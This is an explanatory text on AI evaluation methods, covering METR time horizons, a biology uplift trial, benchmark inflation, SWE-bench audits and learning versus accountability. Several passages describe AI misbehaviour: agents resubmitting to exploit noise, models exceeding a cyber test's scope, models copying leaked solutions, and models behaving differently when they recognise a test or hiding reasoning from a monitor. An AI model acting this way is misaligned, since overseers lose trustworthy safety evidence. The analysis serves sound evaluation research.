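In return, the team can tolerate a lot of noise. A rise from 90 to 92 per cent on 400 requests could easily be chance, but if the change took little effort, the engineers can keep it and test again next week. The release committee would want stronger evidence before relying on that rise. Noise is still harmful when somebody exploits it. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Engineers with a deadline might be tempted to do the same.

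### Who pays for a wrong result

During development, a wrong evaluation result usually harms only the developer. Engineers might waste a week on a fault that does not exist. If they miss a real fault, the public can't use the model yet, and a later test may catch it.

That protection disappears if the later test misses the same failures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear measure of success. Automated researchers could make systematic errors in this work that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developer would then release the model, wrongly believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures with established benchmarks, so their results provide little evidence about tasks that lack a clear measure of success.

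The test itself can also go wrong. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes exceeded the permitted scope of a routine cyber evaluation. The institute had run the evaluation in controlled practice networks, but a model that escaped one could harm people outside the test.

Once a system is in use, its users bear much of the burden of both faults and repairs. Developers continue testing after release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue during deployment. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the released ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that could, under certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other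 websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, but users were exposed until then.

A repair to Claude Fable 5 had a more visible drawback. In June 2026, after Amazon reported a jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a classifier that, according to the Miami Herald, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the new safeguards before the government lifted the ban, which had lasted two weeks. The Decoder reports that the new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

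## Evaluating to gain general knowledge

The safety team found that its model answered 18 of 30 harmful requests presented as stories, and it began fixing that model. The university researcher wants to know whether stories weaken refusals in language models generally, and if so, why. Her answer could help other developers or apply to models that nobody has trained yet.

In AI, knowledge development means testing claims that go beyond one model. These claims may be about a trend, such as how quickly models learn to complete longer tasks, or the cause of a behaviour, such as whether training on fiction weakens refusals. They may also be about users, such as whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory, or about a test, such as whether a biology benchmark predicts how much help those novices get. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can guarantee safety, but they still value them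 as basic science because evaluations can show how a model's size, design and training data affect its behaviour.

Governments pay for some of this work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that research was one of three core functions of the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, alongside standards and cooperation. None of these institutes had regulatory powers.

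### From scores to claims

The researcher could send the 400 requests to thirty models and publish a table of refusal rates. A buyer might find the table useful, but it would not explain much about why the models differ. If one model refused 90 per cent of the requests and another refused 70, the reason could be a difference in training or a filter that was switched on for only one of them. If the researcher replaced 100 blunt requests with 100 framed as stories, both rates would probably fall, even though neither model had changed.

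Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes measuring a system's performance on a test from measuring the capability behind it. For a system that solves mazes, performance is the share of mazes it solved. A capability might be the largest maze it can reliably solve, which should stay the same whatever mixture of mazes the testers choose. Measuring a capability is harder because evaluators have to know what makes one maze more difficult than another. Burden thinks this is necessary because the point of evaluation is to predict what a system will do outside the test.

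To test her claim about stories, the researcher could compare plain and fictional versions of the same requests, as the safety team did, but on one model from each of ten developers. If nine of the ten models refused noticeably fewer of the fictional versions, that would be good evidence of a common weakness, though weaker if several of the developers used the same training data. To find out whether creative-writing training caused the weakness, she would need copies of a model from before and after that training, which often only its developer has.

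### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has developed a method for comparing models across many years. Ordinary benchmarks do this badly because one that was hard for the models of 2019 is too easy for those of 2026, and one that is hard now would have given every early model a score near zero. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore rated each task by the time a skilled person needs to do it, a scale that does not depend on any model.

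They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. The longest took up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks while being timed. This took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, but had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

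AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

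Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is usually four to six times shorter than its horizon. If it is five times shorter for this agent, the curve predicts 80 per cent success on 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent on five-hour tasks.

The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so an agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always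 succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What the trend supports

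Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every horizon would be too long, which would raise the whole line but leave its slope much the same. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, a possible bias that the post did not test.

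An error in the level of the time horizons also affects a forecast less than the choice of years used to estimate the trend. If every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast based on doubling every seven months would be wrong by about 23 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold under the original estimate.

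The trend describes AI performance on these tasks, and equal steps along it may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

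Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability on METR's tasks, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, their estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a better record of ability on those tasks than of the length of human work, which is a reason to doubt that a one-month horizon corresponds to a month of somebody's job.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying METR's trend to jobs. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, so a task that takes a newcomer an afternoon may take an expert only half an hour. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, although Kwa and colleagues found a similar rate of improvement on them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that improvement is slower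 in real work. It uses OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. These data count against applying the trend directly to research jobs, but a few months of one company's data on different tasks can't overturn a trend of several years.

Developers also can't use a general trend to predict when a particular dangerous skill will appear. Barnett and Thiergart point out that predicting this requires a simpler "precursor" skill that reliably appears first, early enough for evaluators to notice it. But the two skills might appear together, for instance if evaluators find a better way to elicit what the model can do.

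### Where the tasks run out

Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even in the larger set, the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the few it fails determine where its curve crosses 50 per cent, and one faulty task can change the result a lot. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

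Longer tasks take a lot of human time to calibrate. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a 100-hour task would take 400 hours, so six such tasks would need nearly as much human work as the whole original study.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take humans, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

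Such tasks are closer to research than debugging a program, but their results are harder to compare over time. Expert judges may change their standards or leave, whereas a scoring program applies the same rule every year. If the tasks change, METR also can't compare new results with old ones unless it runs older models on the new tasks, and it may no longer have access to those models. Kwa and colleagues could not get the original GPT-3, so they tested the closest available substitute.

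### A trial in a biology laboratory

Time horizons measure AI working alone, whereas uplift studies measure how much AI helps people. The most reliable uplift studies are randomised trials, which use chance to decide who gets the AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, that tested whether language models would help novices acquire laboratory skills that could be used to make a dangerous virus.

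The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

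Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, which was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

That doesn't prove the models were useless. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

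Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not registered in advance. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task like these 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval, which under their statistical model has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect or even hindered people somewhat, but a threefold improvement is unlikely. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results hint at a modest benefit, which a larger trial would have to confirm.

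The trial provides evidence about benchmarks as well as models. Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts, who write the benchmark questions, know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, while novices often can't. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. These results give policymakers who want to regulate the help models give novices a good reason to ask for laboratory evidence alongside benchmark scores.

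But the trial came too late to affect the release of the models it tested. Most were available before it started, and participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, after their release. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Two days later, METR added two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, to its chart. A release committee could hardly have waited for the results, and it could not safely assume that they held for the next model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because both models and their users are likely to improve. A later committee can still use the trial's design and its figures for how well novices do with the internet alone.

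### What a general claim needs

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND study by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), 16 practitioners described similar methodological problems at every stage of such trials. Emerging solutions include standard task libraries and evaluation software with recorded versions.

The biology trial shows why both would help. If Hong and colleagues had had a library of tasks that other novices had already tried, they might have known how few participants would succeed and recruited more participants. Version records would help because the available models changed during the trial, so its result describes a changing mixture of them. The researchers could have used the same models throughout, but their result would then have described models that were even more out of date.

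Claims about effects require a control group. Without the 76 people who had only the internet, a reader would have learned that four novices produced a virus with help from AI, and might have attributed their success to the AI. To make claims about trends, researchers have to keep the tasks and scoring rules the same or run the old and new versions side by side.

Claims about models in general need evidence from several models and many different tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In METR's data, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, while Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would have been about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent. An eighth attempt at the same task therefore adds little, and the researcher would usually learn more from a new task.

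Published methods let other people find mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian could question METR's scale because METR publishes its data and analysis code. Null results, in which a study finds no clear effect, should also be published. If 20 teams test a useless safety method and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, on average one team will appear to find an improvement. If only that team publishes, other developers may adopt the method. Hong and colleagues registered their trial's main outcome in advance, which made a null result harder to hide, and they reported that outcome prominently although it showed no benefit.

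### Publishing methods without publishing dangers

The case for publishing details is weaker when they are dangerous. If the researcher released the 40 harmful answers from the cyber test, others could check whether the grader had counted them correctly, but criminals could use the code. She can publish the scoring rule, the model versions, the kinds of request and the counts, and show the transcripts only to researchers she has reason to trust. She may also withhold test items so that developers don't train on them. METR publishes its results but keeps many of its tasks private for a similar reason.

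How long researchers should withhold details depends on the danger. A researcher can often describe a software flaw once its developer has fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous. In the biology trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing and approved the paper. Two funders were represented on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The funders had no authority over the trial's design. Still, their presence on the board would have been a bigger problem if the trial had found that the models greatly helped novices, because the companies would have had an interest in withholding that result and there would also have been security reasons to withhold it.

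Commercial secrets raise a different problem, since the company that benefits from secrecy may decide what to remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other AI developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust. An official might reasonably act on METR's judgement of Anthropic, but researchers elsewhere can't use the missing evidence to find out whether AI speeds up other laboratories in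 the same way.

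## Using one test both to improve a system and to judge it

A developer that has paid for one set of 400 cyber requests will be tempted to use it both to improve a model and to judge its safety. The safety team runs the requests on each new version of the model and keeps the version that refuses the most. The team then gives that version's score to the release committee as evidence that the model is safe. The committee has reason to distrust the score, because the team chose the version for scoring well on the same requests.

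### Order and level

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready. A team improving a system needs to know only which version scores higher. If version B refuses more requests than version A, the team keeps B, whether the true refusal rates for A and B are 90 and 93 per cent or 80 and 83. A committee judging the system needs to know the actual rate. If its pass mark is 92 per cent, it should approve B in the first case and reject it in the second. Koyejo calls a benchmark used for improvement a compass and one used for judgement a certificate, and links the two uses to Scriven's formative and summative evaluation.

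Koyejo's main evidence comes from image recognition. By the late 2010s researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* with 10,000 new photographs. They collected these from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid online workers to select them under much the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, and the best model dropped from about 83 to 72 per cent, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

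Recht and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

The adaptivity gap is how much years of tuning on the old photographs had inflated the old score. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new photographs. The generalisation gap is the effect of chance in which photographs were drawn, which for 10,000 photographs is at most about one point either way. The newest models came after the most tuning, so they should have lost the most if tuning had caused most of the fall, but they tended to lose slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new photographs were harder, although they can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's old score equally.

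The researchers also showed that a small change in how a test is prepared can make it harder. They drew three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how many of the workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category. Average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest, a difference about as large as the gain from years of progress.

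Koyejo treats this result as proof that models can keep their ranking even when their scores change, but warns that this is no general law. The models that Recht and colleagues tested scored from 21 to 83 per cent on the old photographs, and models with widely different scores will usually stay in the same order. Some models with similar scores did change places, with the top model falling to third and the fourth rising to first. A safety team mostly compares versions with similar scores. If one version has a true refusal rate of 90 per cent and another 91, and each is tested on a separate random sample of 400 requests, the worse version will score higher about three times in ten.

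A change in how evaluators run the test can also reverse the order of the models' scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on questions about sycophancy, first directly and then through a harness that split each question into parts for separate calls to the model. The harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. It often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the two conditions were not quite the same test, but a developer could easily make that change without noticing.

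Practitioners already treat a model's rank and its absolute level of capability differently. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel, Koyejo and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them. All of them used scores to compare models. Academic researchers often accepted a higher score as success in itself, and one interviewee said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People who worked on products or policy usually wanted more evidence. A policy researcher said that informing policy requires understanding "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities", and a software developer said he had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark.

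Only three of the 19 worked in policy, so the interviews are better evidence of how such people reason than of how many agree. The interviews also complicate Koyejo's division. Hardy and colleagues found that a low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it released. A committee can reasonably refuse a version that scores far below the last one even if it doesn't know either version's true level, but it needs to know that level to approve a release.

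### The best of 20 versions

Suppose the safety team makes 20 versions of the model in a month, and every one of them truly refuses 90 per cent of the large pool of requests from which the 400 came. Their scores will still differ by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

If each version's score is an independent draw, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The team can therefore expect its highest-scoring version to score about 90 + 1.87 × 1.5 = 92.8 per cent and pass the 92 per cent mark, although no version's true rate is that high. A single version has about a one in ten chance of reaching 92 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is nearly nine in ten, even though nobody has cheated and no version has learned anything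 from the test.

The scores would be independent only if the team drew a new random 400 requests for each version. Normally it reuses the same ones, so the scores are correlated, because an easy set of requests raises every version's score. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected best score falls to about 91.4 per cent, and at least one version would pass the mark only about a third of the time. But reusing the requests also means that if they happen to be easy, all 20 scores are too high, and the team can't detect this by comparing the scores with one another.

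A fresh test removes the effect of selection on the score. If the committee draws another 400 requests from the pool and gives them once to the chosen version, its expected score is 90 per cent again, however closely the earlier scores were correlated. The version still has about a one in ten chance of passing by luck.

In practice, some versions are better than others. Suppose the true refusal rates vary around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the team again scores each version on its own 400 requests. On average, the top score will be about 94 per cent, and the version that earned it will have a true rate of about 92. Choosing that version gains the team about two points, so the test helped improve the system. But if the committee took the score at face value, it would overestimate the model's refusal rate by about two points.

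### Training, leaks and recognition

Choosing the best of many versions inflates a score without changing any of the models. Training can also inflate the score, in ways a new test may not correct.

One way is training on the test task, which means giving the model a lot of practice on the kind of item in the test. The team might train its model on thousands of blunt requests for ransomware and fake bank pages, none of them among the 400. The model would then do better on the test and on any fresh set of blunt requests, but it might be no better at refusing a patient criminal who asks indirectly. Koyejo cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who found that developers give their models different amounts of this practice, which distorts comparisons between them. Koyejo does not consider this cheating, but it can make a model with more practice score above a better one, so even the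 ranking becomes unreliable.

Contamination means the test items or their answers have leaked into the training data. A model trained on the 400 requests, each paired with a refusal, may refuse those but answer close variants. Testing the model on new, unpublished requests would expose this.

It is harder to catch a model recognising that it is being tested. A version might refuse 97 per cent of requests that look like a test but only 85 per cent of those that look like ordinary use. It would score well on the 400 requests, so the team would keep it, though nobody meant to reward a model for spotting tests. It would also refuse 97 per cent of fresh requests in the same style, so the committee would learn of the difference only from requests that look ordinary, or from records of what the model did in use.

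| Source of inflation | Would fresh requests of the same kind expose it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of many versions | Yes | More requests, which reduce the noise |
| Training on the test task | Mostly not | Requests of a different kind |
| Leaked items or answers | Yes, if the requests are unpublished | Searching the training data for the old items |
| Recognising the test | No | Requests that resemble ordinary use |

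### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. Developers widely used the scores to advertise new models, and OpenAI tracks such abilities as part of its Preparedness Framework. So the same benchmark was used for marketing, research and decisions about safety.

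In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, and so rejected fixes that worked.

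OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the problem statement word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled the name of a parameter from a project's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem description didn't mention it.

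Flawed tests lower the score, while leaked answers raise it. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that o3 struggled with and cannot be extended to the full 500, but it still represents 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that had not seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84 per cent, and the best score had already risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Near that ceiling, a model that remembers the answers can score higher than one that programs better.

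OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classed 249. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30 per cent were broken.

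A model that passes 80.3 per cent of the 731 tasks has passed 587. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the model's passes came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, and copying may explain other passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

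A rise of 57 points in eight months is probably at least partly real, and developers may well have learned something from the score. But OpenAI says that results like these inform its deployment and safety decisions, where an error of this size could matter. If a test understates a model's programming ability, the model might be rated below a danger threshold that it has reached.

### School tests in Kentucky and Texas

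Education researchers met the same problem when American states began to reward and punish schools according to test scores. Kentucky did this in the early 1990s with a new test, KIRIS. Its designers used demanding written tasks as well as short questions, partly because they hoped the written tasks would resist coaching. In a RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1999) checked the results against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties for schools.

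Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, rose sharply from 1992 to 1994, while scores on the national test did not rise. Mathematics scores did rise on the national test, but only by about a quarter as much as on KIRIS and no more than in other states. The study also found that schools with large KIRIS gains tended to show an unusually wide gap between their pupils' results on reused questions and on new ones, which suggests that teachers had coached pupils on old questions. In Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

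Kentucky's children may still have become better readers later. The state's average on the national reading test rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, according to an analysis by Lauress Wise. The gain looked doubtful because Kentucky had left more pupils out of the 1998 test. But Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that it held up when a researcher allowed for the missing pupils. Nobody could have distinguished this gain from the earlier one without the national test.

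Texas wrote new questions every year and published the old ones, yet it had a similar problem. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-grade reading in 1994 and 1998. Groups of pupils gained between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, but on the national test white pupils gained 0.13 and pupils of colour 0.15. The state test's new questions closely resembled the previous year's in format and content, so a teacher could prepare a class for them without having seen them, which is close to training on the test task.

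Kentucky and Texas were conspicuous cases. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite an earlier study of 26 states from 2003 to 2005, in which trends on state tests exceeded those on national tests by 0.08 standard deviations on average. This is a reason to expect some inflation in a test that people work towards, but not to assume that most of the gain is false. AI developers may face more inflation than schools do, because a safety team can run its test every night instead of once a year.

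### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a held-out test, which the team never sees during development. The developer could set aside 200 of the 400 requests for the committee. However, the standard error on 200 requests is 2.1 points, so a score of 90 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 86 to 94 per cent. The team's scores on its own half would also be noisier, so it would more often keep the worse version of the model. Writing 400 additional requests avoids both problems but costs more.

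Making a high-quality test also takes a lot of work. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and many flawed problems still remained. The company now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, and it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

New requests also have to be as hard as the old ones. The ImageNet experiment shows how difficult this is, even for researchers who closely follow the original procedure. Suppose the chosen version scores 94 per cent on the team's requests and 90 per cent on the committee's. The team may have overfitted, or the committee's requests may be harder. To check, the developer can run both sets on an old model that nobody tuned on either. If the old model also loses four points, difficulty is the likelier explanation. But with 400 requests in each set, the two models' drops could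 differ by several points through chance, so a firm answer would take thousands of requests.

Limiting queries means restricting how often the team can use the committee's test, or how much the team learns each time. Withholding the exact score is not enough. Suppose the pass mark is 92 per cent and the team learns only whether each version passed. If the team can submit 20 equally good versions and their scores are independent, it has nearly a nine in ten chance that at least one will pass. With three submissions, the chance is a little over a quarter. The committee could instead allow 20 submissions and raise the mark to about 94 per cent, which would cut the chance of an undeserved pass to roughly 5 per cent. But a version that truly refuses 94 per cent of requests would then fail about half the time.

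Recht and colleagues describe a subtler limit, the Ladder algorithm that Blum and Hardt devised for machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only when that score beats the previous best by a clear margin, so entrants can't climb the rankings through small gains that come from luck. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to, and that this is one possible reason years of tuning on ImageNet did so little harm. A safety team using the Ladder could no longer see small improvements that might add up.

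Rotating the items protects against leaked answers and coaching on particular questions. The Texas results suggest that it protects much less against training on the test task. Koretz explains in Education Week (2008) that inflating a score requires some advance knowledge of this year's test, and that the format, style and content are usually predictable enough to provide it. A committee that wants to surprise the team therefore has to change the kind of request as well as the wording. It might use indirect questions one quarter and long conversations the next. But making the test harder to predict also makes its scores a less useful measure of progress between quarters.

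The national school test gives each pupil only a sample of the questions, so it can cover more of the subject in the same time. The people who administer it have no stake in the outcome. But it does not run every year and gives no results for individual schools. A government institute could run a similarly broad test on many AI models to learn whether developers' own scores were drifting upwards, but a committee with a launch next week would still need its own test.

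Keeping a test secret also stops outsiders from checking it. OpenAI's engineers could examine SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks because its makers had published them. If the tasks had been private, their faults might have misled people for years. Texas's practice of publishing questions after their last use is a fair compromise for tests that are safe to publish.

Finally, a developer can keep one signal out of training. Suppose a monitor reads the model's written reasoning and flags 30 of the 400 transcripts because the model seems to have noticed the test. The team could train the model until the flags disappear, but the model might stop writing about tests while still noticing them, and the committee would have lost its best warning. To keep the signal useful, the team has to look for the cause elsewhere, such as in the training data, and must not reward versions for a lower count. It must also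 avoid choosing among 20 versions by that count, which would bring back the selection effect even without training. This is hard for engineers who can see the fault and could make it disappear from the results, especially if the committee rejects a model because of the flags and they know which number has to fall before the next meeting.

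## When bad results carry penalties: learning against accountability

An engineer who knows that the committee will reject a model for its 30 flagged transcripts can run the monitor on fewer transcripts or postpone it until after the launch. Either is easier than training the model to avoid the flags. A fresh, secret set of requests doesn't solve this problem, because it helps only if somebody tests the model on it.

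To learn from an evaluation, a developer needs staff who look for faults and report them. Committees, regulators and courts hold the developer accountable by attaching penalties to those faults, such as a delayed launch, a fine or a lawsuit, but heavier penalties give the developer less reason to look for faults.

### The debate in policy research

Evaluators of public policy met this conflict well before AI developers did. Lehtonen (2005), in *OECD Environmental Performance Review Programme*, traces the growing interest in evaluating environmental policy to two movements. New Public Management brought business methods into government, and its supporters valued evaluation mainly as a way to hold agencies to account. Supporters of the other movement sought policies that could cope with complexity, uncertainty and conflicting values, and they valued evaluation as a way to learn. Lehtonen notes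 that people often considered the two approaches mutually exclusive, but that more recent writers stressed that they complement each other.

The case for separating learning from accountability is simple. An official who expects punishment will withhold the files that would explain a failure, and if an evaluator promises discretion to get them, the public has little to judge by. The case for combining the two is that each works badly alone. Officials who never have to answer for a fault may study it at length without fixing it, and a legislature that punishes a failure without understanding it may fund the same failure again.

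The programme that Lehtonen studied aims at both learning and accountability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, approved the plan for it in December 1991. Governments review one another's environmental policies, and the goals include continuous dialogue among them and greater accountability to public opinion. The penalty for a bad review is low because the reviewers cannot fine anybody and can expect to be reviewed themselves. A government that doesn't mind some embarrassment can therefore ignore the result.

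Schoenefeld and Jordan, who study environmental evaluation in the European Union, add politics to learning and accountability as a third reason for evaluation, because people also commission evaluations to gain influence over a policy or to take that influence away from others. They quote Chelimsky's remark that claiming a single purpose for evaluation "flies in the face of past and current practice", but complain that she left politics out. An AI developer might likewise publish a frightening result because it wants a certain law passed.

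Whether learning and accountability can coexist therefore depends a good deal on how much a finding harms the person who makes it, and on who else might make the same finding.

### A developer's reasons not to look

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the model in the example has a serious fault that the 400 requests do not reveal, such as helping attackers who split a harmful request into ten innocent-looking questions. A proper search would cost the developer $1 million. Finding the fault early would save $10 million in later repairs, compensation and lost customers. The search would therefore save 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million on average, twice its cost.

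Now suppose that a finding also triggers a delay that costs $8 million. The expected gain from searching, in millions, falls to

0.2 × (10 − 8) = 0.4

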